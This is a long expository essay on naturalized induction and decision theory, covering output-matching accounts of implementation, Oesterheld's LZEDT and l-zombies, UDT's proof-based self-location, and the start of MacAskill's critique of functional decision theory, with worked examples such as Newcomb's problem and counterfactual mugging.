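Emmy could avoid choosing a level of description by looking only at a process's outputs. Oesterheld considered this in his first 2017 post, where he suggested that a physical process runs a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. On this view, agent 2 is an instance of Emmy if its button goes down exactly when hers does. Oesterheld thought the idea was on the right track but unsuitable as a solution to the BPB problem. He returned to it a month later, in the post that Treutlein shared, calling it "behaviorist", a word for psychologists who studied behaviour without referring to inner states.

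The proposal avoids much of the trouble with accounts of implementation. Emmy only needs to know whether the button goes down, so she doesn't have to decide whether a high voltage inside agent 2 means 1 or 0. She also doesn't have to open agent 2 up. Watching a sealed device would rarely tell her its algorithm, since several different algorithms can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs (LibreTexts, *Algorithms from Artifacts*).

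### Two ways to sort a list

Oesterheld's main objection is that two processes can agree in their outputs without having similar subjective experiences. His example is a pair of sorting methods. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. In the lecture notes *15-150 Lecture 6*, it turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into the sorted halves 1, 3 and 2, 4, then merges them into 1, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, so it reaches the same list by going from 3 to 1, 3 to 1, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 3, 4, without ever producing the pair 2, 4.

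A sorting program presumably feels nothing, and Oesterheld put "subjective experiences" in quotation marks. But if an agent's experiences depend on the steps it goes through, two agents could always make the same choices and still have very different experiences, or one could have none.

However, a stricter standard than matching outputs is hard to state. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* describes equivalent algorithms as those that give the same results for the same inputs, and adds that an equivalence may also cover the history of the computation. It is unclear how much of that history should count. In *When are two algorithms the same*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2009) argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". If they are right, someone who finds equal outputs too loose a test can't simply require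 the same algorithm instead.

Whether the objection matters for choice depends on the decision theory. Suppose that both agents in One Button Per Agent sort the same list of numbers and press if the middle number is even. Emmy uses merge sort and agent 2 uses insertion sort. If Emmy presses, so does agent 2, and the 50 units are lost regardless of what either agent felt while sorting. An EDT agent can therefore ignore the difference in method. A commenter under *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*, a forum post about functional decision theory, similarly wants a decision theory to recognize when two dissimilar algorithms are functionally equivalent.

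The sorting method can still matter through side effects such as running time. *Merge Sorts*, a teaching page, estimates that a home computer needs about one second to merge-sort a million items and 2.8 hours to insertion-sort them. If the buttons stop working after an hour, agent 2, which uses insertion sort, never presses. So "same output" has to mean the same output in time to make a difference.

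The objection affects a CDT agent's choice because she has to ask whether she might be agent 2. If she can notice herself sorting the two halves of the list, she knows she isn't agent 2, and she presses. Experience also matters for updating. In One Button Per World, Emmy keeps world 2 as a possibility only if something there has observed what she has observed, but a process there could press its button at the right moment for some unrelated reason.

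### Match rate and dependence

Oesterheld also objected that the dependence between two random variables is not a single number. Getting the probability that a process runs an algorithm would require reducing a table of probabilities to one number, and he saw no clear way to do that.

For two buttons, the table has three free entries. Let s be the probability that Emmy presses, α the probability that agent 2 presses if she does, and β the probability that agent 2 presses if she doesn't. The obvious summary is the match rate, the probability that both do the same thing:

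m = s · α + (1 − s) · (1 − β).

Suppose s is 0.9 and agent 2 presses 90% of the time whatever Emmy does, so α and β are both 0.9. The match rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It is also 0.82 if α is 0.82 and β is 0.18. In the first case, Emmy's choice is no evidence about agent 2's, and EDT values pressing at +1. In the second, her pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses by Δ = α − β = 0.64, and EDT values pressing at 1 − 50 · 0.64 = −31.

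Δ is the better summary, and in a problem with two acts and these payoffs, an EDT agent needs nothing else from the table. With three acts, one difference is not enough, because Agent 2 might copy Emmy whenever she chooses the first act but ignore which of the other two she chooses. Oesterheld mentions that anyone who thinks running an algorithm is all or nothing can avoid this problem by requiring perfect correlation.

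### A jammed button, a near match and a contrarian

Suppose a jammed machine that always presses replaces agent 2, and Emmy also presses. If matching her actual output is enough to make something an instance of her, the machine is one. But whether it matches depends on a choice she is still making. A CDT agent who expects to press counts the machine as an instance of herself, gives probability 1/2 to being in its room, and values pressing at −24.5, so she decides not to press. Once she expects not to press, the machine no longer matches her and pressing is worth +1, so she changes her mind again. Her deliberation settles only if she expects to press with probability 2/51, or about 3.9%. But the machine will press whatever she does, so none of this should matter, and she might as well press and collect her 1 unit.

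The next machine matches Emmy 90% of the time, whichever act she chooses. Here Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected value of pressing under EDT is −39. If a process must correlate perfectly with Emmy's choice to be an instance of her decision algorithm, the machine isn't an instance, and she presses if she follows CDT. She would also press if the machine matched her 999,999 times in a million, which seems reckless.

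Lowering the threshold to 90% makes this machine an instance of Emmy, but being an instance is then not transitive. A second machine could match the first 90% of the time and Emmy only 80% of the time, which would make it an instance of the first machine but not of Emmy.

Treating being an instance as a matter of degree avoids the cut-off, as long as the degree is not the match rate. A tossed coin matches Emmy half the time. If that made it half an instance, a CDT agent who divided her credence in proportion would assign probability 1/3 to being the coin and would value pressing at −16. If the degree is Δ, the coin gets zero and the 90% machine gets 0.8.

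A contrarian machine that always does the opposite of what Emmy does has a match rate of zero, the lowest possible, even though her choice determines what it does. Under EDT, pressing is worth 51 units more than not pressing, because it also stops the machine from destroying 50. CDT recommends pressing too, so ignoring the machine does no harm here. But if the machine's button creates 50 units instead, the total is 1 if Emmy presses and 50 if she doesn't. A CDT agent who doesn't count the machine as an instance presses and forgoes 49 units.

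She could count the machine by relabelling its acts, so that leaving its button alone represents a decision to press. With probability 1/2 of being the machine, she then values a decision to press at ½ · 1 − ½ · 50 = −24.5 and refrains. Engineers do something similar when they let a low voltage stand for 1. But this requires her to choose labels, which is one of the tasks that output matching seemed to make unnecessary.

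### Agreement by accident and agreement Emmy can count on

A long record of agreement may be of little use. Suppose that every morning for 100 days, an engineer has told Emmy and agent 2 to press harmless buttons, and both have done so. Since neither has ever refused, Emmy can learn almost nothing from the record about what agent 2 will do if she refuses today.

Emmy can also have this information without any record of past choices. The main example in *Can you control the past* is a prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic software twins that receive exactly the same inputs. If Emmy knows that she and agent 2 are such twins, she can rule out every world in which they choose differently, even if this is the first choice either has made. The essay concludes that such a twin can write on a whiteboard light-years away by writing on the one in front of her.

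So the correlation that matters for choice is the one in Emmy's beliefs, and Δ depends on what she knows. If she sees through a window that agent 2's button is already down, she expects it to be down whatever she does. Δ then drops to zero, and by this standard agent 2 stops being an instance of her. That is tolerable in a rule about which processes to take into account when choosing, but strange in an account of which processes run an algorithm, because looking at a computer's output doesn't change its program.

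When Emmy calculates Δ, she must also distinguish supposing an output from observing one. A comment under *What program are you* draws this distinction for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. If Emmy *saw* an exact copy of her decision procedure press a button, she could infer that pressing had the higher expected utility, perhaps because someone had disconnected the harmful button. She cannot infer this when she only supposes that her own procedure will output "press", or each act would look best as soon as she considered it. The commenter regarded the problem as unsolved within timeless decision theory. Because of this difference between supposing and observing, output matching can give the wrong Δ if it relies on a table of observed frequencies, even when the frequencies are accurate.

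Some believed correlations also come from something other than a shared decision algorithm. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to EDT, smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The lesion is therefore correlated with the decision to smoke, so it passes the test for being an instance of the smoker, though hardly anyone would say that it runs her decision algorithm. A defender can answer that once she has taken her own desires into account, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice. If so, Δ is zero and the lesion fails the test. Oesterheld doesn't think that such problems refute EDT, but anyone who does will object to a bridge that brings them into CDT.

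### CDT with an output-matching bridge

In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) argues that uncertainty about being the predictor's simulation makes decision theories "more updateless", because the chooser reasons without yet knowing her place in the thought experiment.

Output matching extends the argument to predictors that don't simulate anyone. *Notes on can you control the past* reaches a similar view by distinguishing a person, with everything she has learned and seen, from her decision algorithm, a much smaller fragment that exists in many more places. On this view, a predictor instantiates the algorithm by reasoning accurately about what it will return. Oesterheld recalled in a comment that Stuart Armstrong had also argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates you or merely predicts you.

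A short calculation shows how far this moves CDT. Suppose an act gains g through the agent's own body and loses L if another process performs it. Give the agent's own body weight 1 and the other process weight Δ, with Δ at least zero. Her credence that she is the other process is then p = Δ/(1 + Δ), and CDT values the act at

(1 − p) · g − p · L = (g − Δ · L)/(1 + Δ).

The numerator, g − Δ · L, is the act's value under EDT for an agent who is sure which body is hers. Dividing it by 1 + Δ never changes its sign, so the two theories recommend the same act in every problem of this form.

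In Newcomb's problem, g is the $1,000 in the transparent box and L is the $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98. The CDT chooser assigns a 49.5% probability to being the predictor's model of her, and expects to lose about $494,000 by taking both boxes. The EDT chooser expects to lose $979,000. Both choosers take one box, and both would switch to two if the predictor's accuracy fell below the EDT threshold of 50.05%. This holds however the predictor works, so the CDT chooser now takes one box even against the statistical predictor that Neal thought she should two-box against. As before, this assumes that the model cares about the real chooser's money.

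The agreement holds only if Δ is the weight. If she used the match rate instead, she would give probability 1/3 to being part of a predictor that only tosses a coin, and would lose $1,000 by taking one box. Δ is preferable because it measures what her choice is evidence for, but that is EDT's own criterion. So this argument does not give CDT a reason to take one box that is independent of EDT.

A CDT theorist can also reject the 49.5%. Someone looking at two boxes knows that she isn't a table of ages and school grades, because a table has no experiences. Neal's argument about simulations did not face this difficulty, since on a functionalist view the simulated chooser has the same experiences as the real one. Oesterheld's sorting objection is a serious problem here. Unless the model has experiences like hers, the 49.5% can't be her credence about where she is, and is just a weight that makes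 CDT give EDT's answer.

### Which processes, and which outputs?

The calculations have all started with agents, buttons and presses, but a table of particle positions lists neither processes nor outputs.

Even in the sorting example, whether two methods match depends on what someone decides to count as the output. *Eboard 24*, a set of class notes on sorting, notes that whether merge sort keeps equal items in their original order depends on how it merges. Suppose a hand of cards contains the eight of spades followed by the eight of hearts. Insertion sort, as people usually write it, leaves them in that order, while a merge sort that takes from the right-hand pile on ties swaps them. The two methods match if the output is a list of ranks but not if it is a list of cards, and no two sorted hands match exactly if the output is described down to the particles.

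Someone therefore has to group physical states into outputs, and if any grouping is allowed, any object can be made to match any agent. Suppose the rock beside Emmy is in a slightly different state in each world model she considers. Someone could label each of those states "press" or "don't press" according to what Emmy does in that model. The rock would then match her in every world, with Δ equal to 1. This is Putnam's construction applied across possible worlds instead of successive minutes.

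Under EDT, counting a rock as an extra instance of Emmy doesn't affect how she evaluates an act, because relabelling the rock changes neither the probability nor the utility of any world. But if she weighs worlds by the number of instances in them, she would wrongly give more weight to worlds with more rocks.

More natural groupings cause the same problem. If a newspaper reports Emmy's decision, each printed copy matches her output. On the self-indication assumption, a world where the newspaper prints a million copies would get about a million times the weight of a world where it prints none. To exclude things that are merely effects of her act, Emmy would already have to know which process in the world model is performing it.

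The same problem affects the other half of the comparison, the agent's own output. A process counts as an instance if its results match *her* output. If her output is the movement of a certain arm, she must already have found her own arm among the particles. If it is the mathematical result of her program, she doesn't need to find an arm, but she has to say which program she is. A commenter on *Can you control the past* asks this, and also asks which instances are running the program. The agent would also need probabilities that connect the physical world to the result of a calculation she hasn't finished.

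## Deciding as if the algorithm existed in every possible world

Oesterheld's own proposal, in *Naturalized induction*, keeps the correlation between a calculation and the physical world but doesn't require the agent to locate itself. He adds an imaginary copy of the agent's algorithm to every world model, so every model contains the agent. The copy has no causal connection to anything physical. When the agent chooses, it pretends to be certain that it is this copy and uses EDT to evaluate the copy's possible outputs.

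Oesterheld calls such a copy a logical zombie, or l-zombie, and the resulting theory LZEDT. He offers the copies only as a useful fiction and does not claim that l-zombies exist, that anyone is one, or that non-actual worlds deserve moral weight.

### What the copy changes in the formula

An ordinary EDT agent needs a bridge to work out P(o | w), the probability that it observes o in world w. The l-zombie observes o in every world, so P(o | w) is always 1 and the observation rules nothing out. In the same notation as before, with z for the l-zombie's output, the rule becomes:

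LZEDT: choose the a in A that maximizes Σ P(w | z = a) · U(w), summing over all w in W,

where P(w | z = a) = P(z = a | w) · P(w) / P(z = a).

In Oesterheld's five-world example, suppose the agent initially thinks the l-zombie is equally likely to output a₁ or a₂. Worlds w₁, w₂ and w₃ are not evidence for either output, while the agents in w₄ and w₅ always do what the l-zombie does. If the l-zombie outputs a₁, the first three worlds keep a probability of 1/5 each, w₄ rises to 2/5 and w₅ falls to zero. If it outputs a₂, w₅ rises to 2/5 and w₄ falls to zero. The first three worlds contribute the same utility either way, so the expected utility of a₁ exceeds that of a₂ by 2/5 · (U(w₄) − U(w₅)). An agent that prefers w₄ to w₅ therefore performs a₁, as it would under EDT.

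An LZEDT agent can give most of its credence to worlds with no agents in them and still choose sensibly. It can't influence those worlds, so they don't affect how it ranks its options.

### Fallenstein's l-zombies

Benja Fallenstein introduced l-zombies in 2014, by analogy with the philosophical zombie, a human body that behaves normally but isn't conscious. An l-zombie is a program that would compute a person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. If someone did run it, it would claim to be conscious and therefore not an l-zombie.

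Fallenstein asked what people should believe in a universe that contains only some of the mathematically possible people. One question is whether someone there may infer from her thoughts that she physically exists, even though the program of an l-zombie (a possible person whose program nobody runs) contains the same inference. Fallenstein provisionally said yes, because the conclusion is true whenever somebody actually draws it, and mistakes in programs that nobody runs usually do no harm.

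L-zombies can do harm if someone predicts what they would choose, which is possible without running the program. A person who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess what it would do with 10,000. Because an l-zombie's choice can affect the real world through such a prediction, Fallenstein concluded that people should choose as if they had not updated on their own existence, though they may still believe that they exist.

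Fallenstein's argument assumes a distinction between the programs a universe runs and those it doesn't. When a reader asked where the boundary lay, she replied that she had no rule for telling whether a cellular automaton contains a given program, and called this a weak point of the view. Finding this rule is the BPB problem. Oesterheld's agent doesn't need such a rule, because it adds an l-zombie to every world model, including those that already contain physical instances.

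### The two buttons again

In One Button Per Agent, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the l-zombie's pressing raises the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 press. Pressing is then worth

d₁ − 50d₂.

If both agents always do what the l-zombie does, this is −49, and Emmy doesn't press the button. If d₁ is 1, the formula is the same as EDT's for an agent who is sure she is agent 1. But here Emmy doesn't need to know which body is hers, because she evaluates both the same way.

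For One Button Per World, suppose the priors are equal and the agent in world 1 always does what the l-zombie does. Let d be the amount by which the l-zombie's pressing raises the probability that world 2's agent presses. Pressing is worth

½ · 1 − ½ · 50d = ½ − 25d,

so Emmy presses only if d is below 0.02.

The formula doesn't fully support Oesterheld's claim that an LZEDT agent never presses in this problem, even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of LZEDT. Oesterheld's reason is that world 2 could be actual. But if a jammed machine in world 2 presses whatever happens, d is zero and pressing is worth +½. World 2 still has probability 1/2, but the 50 units there are lost whether or not Emmy presses, so she does better by pressing.

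His claim does hold if world 2's agent reaches the same outputs by a different method, as in the example of merge sort and insertion sort. Then d is 1 and pressing is worth −24.5, so Emmy refuses because the agents' outputs are correlated, whether or not the two methods count as the same algorithm. The problem statement describes the two agents as similar, so Oesterheld may have been assuming a strong correlation. Even with perfect correlation, Emmy presses if world 2's prior probability is below 1/51.

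### Choosing without updating

Counterfactual mugging is the standard test of updatelessness. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the money.

An agent who updates on tails sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay. But before the coin flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent uses this figure even after seeing the coin. So does an LZEDT agent, because the l-zombie that sees tails also exists in the heads world. If paying raises the probability of the predictor's reward by Δ, the agent values paying at $5,000Δ − $50 and pays whenever Δ is above 1%.

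Updatelessness can also save money. A commenter under *Naturalized induction* raised the XOR Blackmail problem, in which a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter if and only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. Under EDT with updating, she pays, because once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any. If the prior probability of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. Treutlein replied that an EDT agent who could commit in advance would commit to refusing. An LZEDT agent refuses without a prior commitment.

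Most defences of updatelessness rest on commitments of this kind. An EDT agent who expected a counterfactual mugging tomorrow would commit today to paying. Oesterheld calls the theory she would adopt "son of EDT". It is updateless only about things she could have been uncertain of when she adopted it, which don't include her own existence.

One of Fallenstein's cases separates the two kinds of updatelessness. Suppose the predictor tossed his coin a million years ago, and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed heads. The agent has always known that the star isn't purple, so she would never have benefited from making a commitment about this coin. If it had landed heads, nobody with her memories would have existed. An LZEDT agent still pays. Fallenstein argued against the corresponding sacrifice in 2010 but had changed her mind by 2014. Oesterheld says that refusing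 to update on one's own existence is often counterintuitive, and thinks that even ordinary updatelessness is best justified by precommitment, which isn't available here.

### Anthropics without counting

Oesterheld notes that LZEDT needs no separate rule for anthropics. It behaves like EDT combined with the self-sampling assumption, which gives the halfer's answer to Sleeping Beauty. Each world has one l-zombie however many times Beauty wakes there, so her credence in tails stays at 1/2. The number of awakenings still affects her choices because it changes how many physical events follow the l-zombie's output.

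This removes the need for an exact count. Take the version in which, on tails, a rough machine stands in for Beauty on Tuesday. Hitchcock's second bet was worth −5 if the machine's run counted as an awakening and zero if it didn't. If the machine's buying follows the l-zombie's to degree δ, an LZEDT agent values the bet at

½ · 10 − ½ · (10 + 10δ) = −5δ,

and doesn't have to decide whether the machine has an awakening.

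LZEDT also avoids the sure loss that Conitzer found for EDT with updating. In his example, Beauty updates on seeing a white room and values a bet at 4. An LZEDT agent who would choose the same way in a black room ignores the evidence of the colour. She values the policy of accepting at ½ · 18 − ½ · 24 = −3, so she turns the bet down. Because she does not update, she draws the boundary around herself only once.

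### Costs

Coin Flip Creation is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor built the agent after tossing a coin. On heads, he built her to take only the opaque box in this problem and put $1 million in it. On tails, he built her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. An EDT agent takes one box, since doing so is evidence of heads. Oesterheld thinks EDT seems to get this case right and isn't sure what LZEDT recommends.

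It depends on how the l-zombie relates to the person the predictor built. The l-zombie's program exists mathematically however the coin lands, so its output may be no evidence about the coin. If so, the person in front of the boxes receives $1 million on heads and $1,000 on tails whatever the output is, and both acts are worth $500,500. But if the agent is unsure which program she runs and assumes that the predictor built that one, an output of "one box" is again evidence of heads. Choosing between these readings requires deciding whether the person in front of the boxes runs the l-zombie's program, which the l-zombie was supposed to make unnecessary.

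LZEDT also inherits the 5-and-10 problem from EDT. An agent can take either $5 or $10. Suppose it reasons about its own program and becomes certain that it will take the $5. It then assigns a probability of zero to taking the $10, so its expected utility conditional on taking the $10 is undefined. If it substitutes a low number for the undefined value, it takes the $5, which confirms its prediction. An agent that conditions on the result of a calculation has to remain uncertain about that result until it has chosen.

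Oesterheld himself raises a more general objection, that LZEDT is "just a very wrong approach to BPB", since it maps the agent onto a fiction when the agent may have real instances. He suggests that it might be more reasonable to keep regular EDT and have the agent treat anything that could be itself as itself. That would avoid the fiction, but the agent would still need a limit on what could be itself, because otherwise all of Putnam's rocks would count.

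### Why the device fails for CDT

A causal version of the theory, which Oesterheld calls "LZCDT", would be useless. The l-zombie has no physical effects, so intervening on its output changes nothing anyone cares about, and every act has the same expected utility. A CDT agent can control a process only if it might be that process, but LZEDT has the agent pretend that it is certainly something else.

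A causalist could change what counts as causation and say that the l-zombie "logically causes" what its physical instances do. Oesterheld believed that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute preferred a theory of this kind. Functional decision theory is one such theory, and it has to specify which physical processes the l-zombie logically causes to act.

### Wei Dai's reply

In a comment on Oesterheld's post, Wei Dai objected that the original UDT already handled naturalized induction in this way. He had intended UDT as a variant of EDT in which the "action" is the fact that a certain source code implements a certain map from inputs to outputs. Others had mostly developed a causal version, but he still thought the evidential version was simpler and saw no conclusive evidence against it. LZEDT looked more complicated to him, and he asked what additional problem it solved.

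Oesterheld answered that he had known that UDT avoids bridges in this way, but not that Wei Dai preferred an evidential version. One of the three differences he gave between UDT and LZEDT was that UDT was not fully specified, because it left its counterfactuals to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", while LZEDT seemed easy to specify, "assuming a solution to naturalized induction". Taken literally, this assumes a solution to the problem LZEDT was meant to avoid. He may have meant a way to assign joint probabilities to physical facts and the results of calculations. But a mathematical intuition module is supposed to provide that too, so it is hard to see LZEDT's advantage.

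He also pointed out that LZEDT isn't logically updateless. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Once an LZEDT agent calculates that the digit is odd, it treats this as settled and refuses to pay. A logically updateless agent would still give weight to the possibility that the digit is even.

The remaining difference is that LZEDT evaluates one output at a time, without explicitly searching for the best policy. Suppose the room in world 1 is blue and the room in world 2 is red, and Emmy sees blue. An LZEDT agent does not rule out world 2, so her choice depends on what her output on seeing blue implies about her output on seeing red. If it implies nothing, she presses, just as if she had learned that she was in world 1. If the two outputs are strongly correlated, pressing looks worth −24.5 and she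 refrains. But the best policy is to press on blue and not on red, which is worth ½ in advance, compared with zero for never pressing. An LZEDT agent can miss this policy, whereas an agent that compares whole policies finds it, so UDT seems the better theory on this point.

Oesterheld agreed that LZEDT was probably equivalent to the most natural evidential kind of logical decision theory, but he thought the reason for adopting it was distinctive. Others had given up EDT mainly because of medical cases like the smoking lesion, whereas he wanted to avoid the BPB problem.

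### Finding instances by proof

The clearest account of how UDT does without an explicit bridge is a comment by cousin_it under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. Another commenter had objected that UDT is inherently Cartesian, since it seems to divide reality in advance into an environment and a program with fixed inputs and outputs. In reply, cousin_it described an agent whose world model is a single program, such as a cellular automaton containing a computer whose operating system runs the agent. Nothing in this world program is labelled, and the agent doesn't know what a transistor is. It does know its own source code, written in some high-level language. A program can contain a complete description of its own source code through a technique called quining.

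The agent then tries to prove theorems of the form "if my program implements this map from inputs to outputs, then the world program behaves like this". To complete such a proof, it may have to notice that some events in the automaton can be read as inputs and others as outputs, and that the relation between them is provably the same as its own map. So it finds its transistors as a step in a proof, and may find several copies of itself the same way. Wei Dai endorsed this account.

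In One Button Per Agent, for example, the world program might contain two routines, R₁ and R₂, neither of which looks like Emmy's source code. The program's utility starts at 0, rises by 1 if R₁ returns "press", and falls by 50 if R₂ returns "press". If Emmy proves that both routines return whatever her program returns, she can conclude that pressing yields −49 and not pressing yields 0. Nobody has to tell her that R₁ or R₂ is an instance of her. If she can connect only R₁ to her program, she can prove that pressing adds 1 through R₁, but she can't determine the total until she can prove something about R₂.

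The same method deals with the anvil. In a discussion of Bensinger's later posts, another reader explained that a UDT agent's models would show the anvil destroying the structures that depend on the agent's output. An agent with ordinary preferences about the world would therefore avoid dropping it, without needing a special hypothesis about what death is like.

Proofs make the 5-and-10 problem worse, however. Let S be the statement "if my program returns 5, I get $5, and if it returns 10, I get nothing". Suppose the agent acts on the first such comparison it proves. If it proved S first, it would return 5 and get $5. S would then be true, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would guarantee S. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent may find this proof and take the $5. In a standard repair,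 the agent first looks for a proof that it *won't* perform some act, and performs that act if it finds one. A sound proof system can't contain such a proof, so the agent never becomes certain of its choice too early.

### Where the bridge went

Yudkowsky accepted that UDT might be part of an account of bridging laws but did not consider it a full solution. He asked how an agent would identify processes computationally equivalent to itself, and how it would update if what counted as its senses wasn't specified in advance. Wei Dai suggested a pre-processor that would encode any sensory data into a digital format for the agent to use as input. Yudkowsky then asked what would happen when someone added a new sensor, since a policy defined on the old inputs doesn't cover the new ones.

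Wei Dai argued that agents face no special difficulty in identifying the physical processes that run their own decision algorithm. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer searching for counterexamples to it will find one, but to apply this to a given machine, someone has to judge whether the machine really is carrying out the search. Judging whether a machine carries out one's own decision procedure is the same kind of problem, and anything that uses mathematics to predict physical systems has to solve problems of this kind anyway. Yudkowsky replied that this reduces one aspect of the problem to another unsolved problem, which he would not call a solution.

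That unsolved problem appears in the LZEDT formula as the term P(z = a | w), the probability that a calculation has a certain result given a complete physical history. The agent still needs this term, although it no longer needs P(o | w). Suppose that in One Button Per World, Emmy gives probability q to the hypothesis that world 2's agent runs her algorithm, and expects that agent's choice to be unrelated to hers if it doesn't. Then d equals q, and she presses if q is below 2%. She had the same threshold under EDT when she treated the bridge as an uncertain hypothesis and updated on it. In this case, LZEDT turns the bridge hypothesis into a correlation without changing her decision.

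The change still helps in other cases. Copies of a newspaper that reports her decision no longer raise the probability of the world they are in. She can also partly test her views about correlation by giving a device problems whose answers she already knows and checking its results, though no such test would tell her whether the device is her.

She still has to say which program the l-zombie runs. In the comment's version of UDT, the agent has its source code in a high-level language. When a reader suggested that an agent might recognize itself from incomplete self-knowledge, as people do, cousin_it replied that this would be good but nobody yet knew how to do it mathematically.

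UDT also needs a new bridge, from physics to what the agent values. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* notes that the original theory defines preferences over the execution histories of programs, but that it seems difficult to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the history of an arbitrary physics program. It proposes that the agent instead value certain bit strings and try to make them more probable under the universal prior. This replaces the search for paperclips with a weighting by description length, as in UDASSA, so the choice of description language matters again. The bridge is also harder to avoid if the agent is selfish. If Emmy wants more money for herself, and not just more money in the world, her utility function has to specify which body in a world model is hers.

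Oesterheld's fiction and Wei Dai's proofs both leave the agent to infer what a calculation implies about the physical world. The theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* instead explicitly represents which computations the universe runs.

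## Functional decision theory and the question of when two processes run the same function

Oesterheld thought that logical decision theories escape the BPB problem and gave this as a reason to adopt one. William MacAskill came close to arguing the reverse in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Functional decision theory (FDT), a logical decision theory, treats processes that run the agent's algorithm differently from those that merely correlate with her choice. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which processes run the same algorithm, so he considers FDT's recommendations deeply indeterminate.

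### A node for the decision function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts from a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and observations and returns an act. While a CDT agent considers what would happen if her body did something different, an FDT agent considers what would happen if the function had a different output, which would also change the behaviour of everything else that depends on it.

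They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on the sum, even if humans built one calculator and aliens built the other. Causal dependence is a special case, so what a scribe copies down from a calculator in Paris also depends on the sum. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink.

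In the formal version, the agent has a probability distribution and a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. Both theories use Pearl's do-operator, which sets one node of the graph and updates only the nodes downstream of it. CDT sets the node for the agent's act, while FDT sets the node for the output of her decision function:

FDT: choose the a in A that maximizes E[U | do(F(o) = a)].

Here E is expected value and F(o) is the output of the agent's decision function when she has observed o. An FDT agent uses o only to pick which node to set, and doesn't rule out worlds by conditioning on it.

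In Newcomb's problem, F has arrows to both the chooser's act and the prediction. Setting F therefore gives each choice the value that EDT gives it, so an FDT agent takes one box.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1 million. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. An EDT agent who treats the correlation as evidence about her own case refrains if smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points. An FDT agent smokes, because her graph has no arrow from F to the lesion, so setting F to "smoke" doesn't change her risk of cancer.

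### Who draws the arrows

In One Button Per Agent, suppose Emmy's graph has an arrow from F to each agent's button. The value of setting F to "press" is then 1 − 50 = −49. Without the arrow to agent 2, the value is +1. If she gives that arrow probability q, the expected value is 1 − 50q, so she presses if q is below 2%.

This calculation contains no credence that Emmy is agent 2. She doesn't have to work out which instance she is, ask whether agent 2 has experiences like hers, or choose between the halfer's and the thirder's way of counting instances. Oesterheld is right to that extent. But when she draws an arrow from F to agent 2's button, she is in effect adopting the bridge hypothesis that the physical process in agent 2's room depends on her function, so she still has to work out which processes are instances of it.

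Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph as an input, and they say that working out how to deduce it from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for their theory. They considered an operator that would revise the agent's probabilities as if any given logical sentence were true, but they did not know how to define it.

They also considered letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function, f, instead of her own, d. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because the predictor has modelled d. The agent would have to imagine every predictor of d behaving as if d gave f's outputs, so she would still need to know which processes are predicting d.

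The arrows also have to reach processes that don't literally compute F. Newcomb's predictor, for example, may have only a mental model of the chooser or some notes on scratch paper. A rule for drawing arrows therefore has to draw one to the notes but not to the lesion.

The rule must also account for inputs. In MacAskill's Bomb case, the chooser must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb if a predictor, who simulated the chooser and errs once in 10²⁴ cases, expected her to take Right. The chooser sees a bomb in Left. MacAskill objects that FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death. A commenter replied that this depends on whether the simulated chooser also saw a bomb. If so, F(bomb) controls both the simulated and the real choice, and taking Left is the better policy judged by the prior probabilities, unless burning to death is worse than losing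 $10²⁶. If the simulated chooser saw an empty box, the simulated choice depends on F(empty), and F(bomb) matters only in the rare case where the predictor errs. FDT then recommends taking Right.

Another reader doubted that F determines anything. An engineer who builds a calculator starts with addition and makes a machine that computes it. Nobody designed people to compute a function, so it seems more natural to say that what a person's brain does determines which function describes her. If so, a different output would mean that a different function describes her, and it is unclear why the output of any other process should also change.

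### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill begins his argument for indeterminacy with two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If it instead marks positive numbers, both calculators add and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact settles which description is correct. The ambiguity is like that of the gate that can be read as computing either AND or OR.

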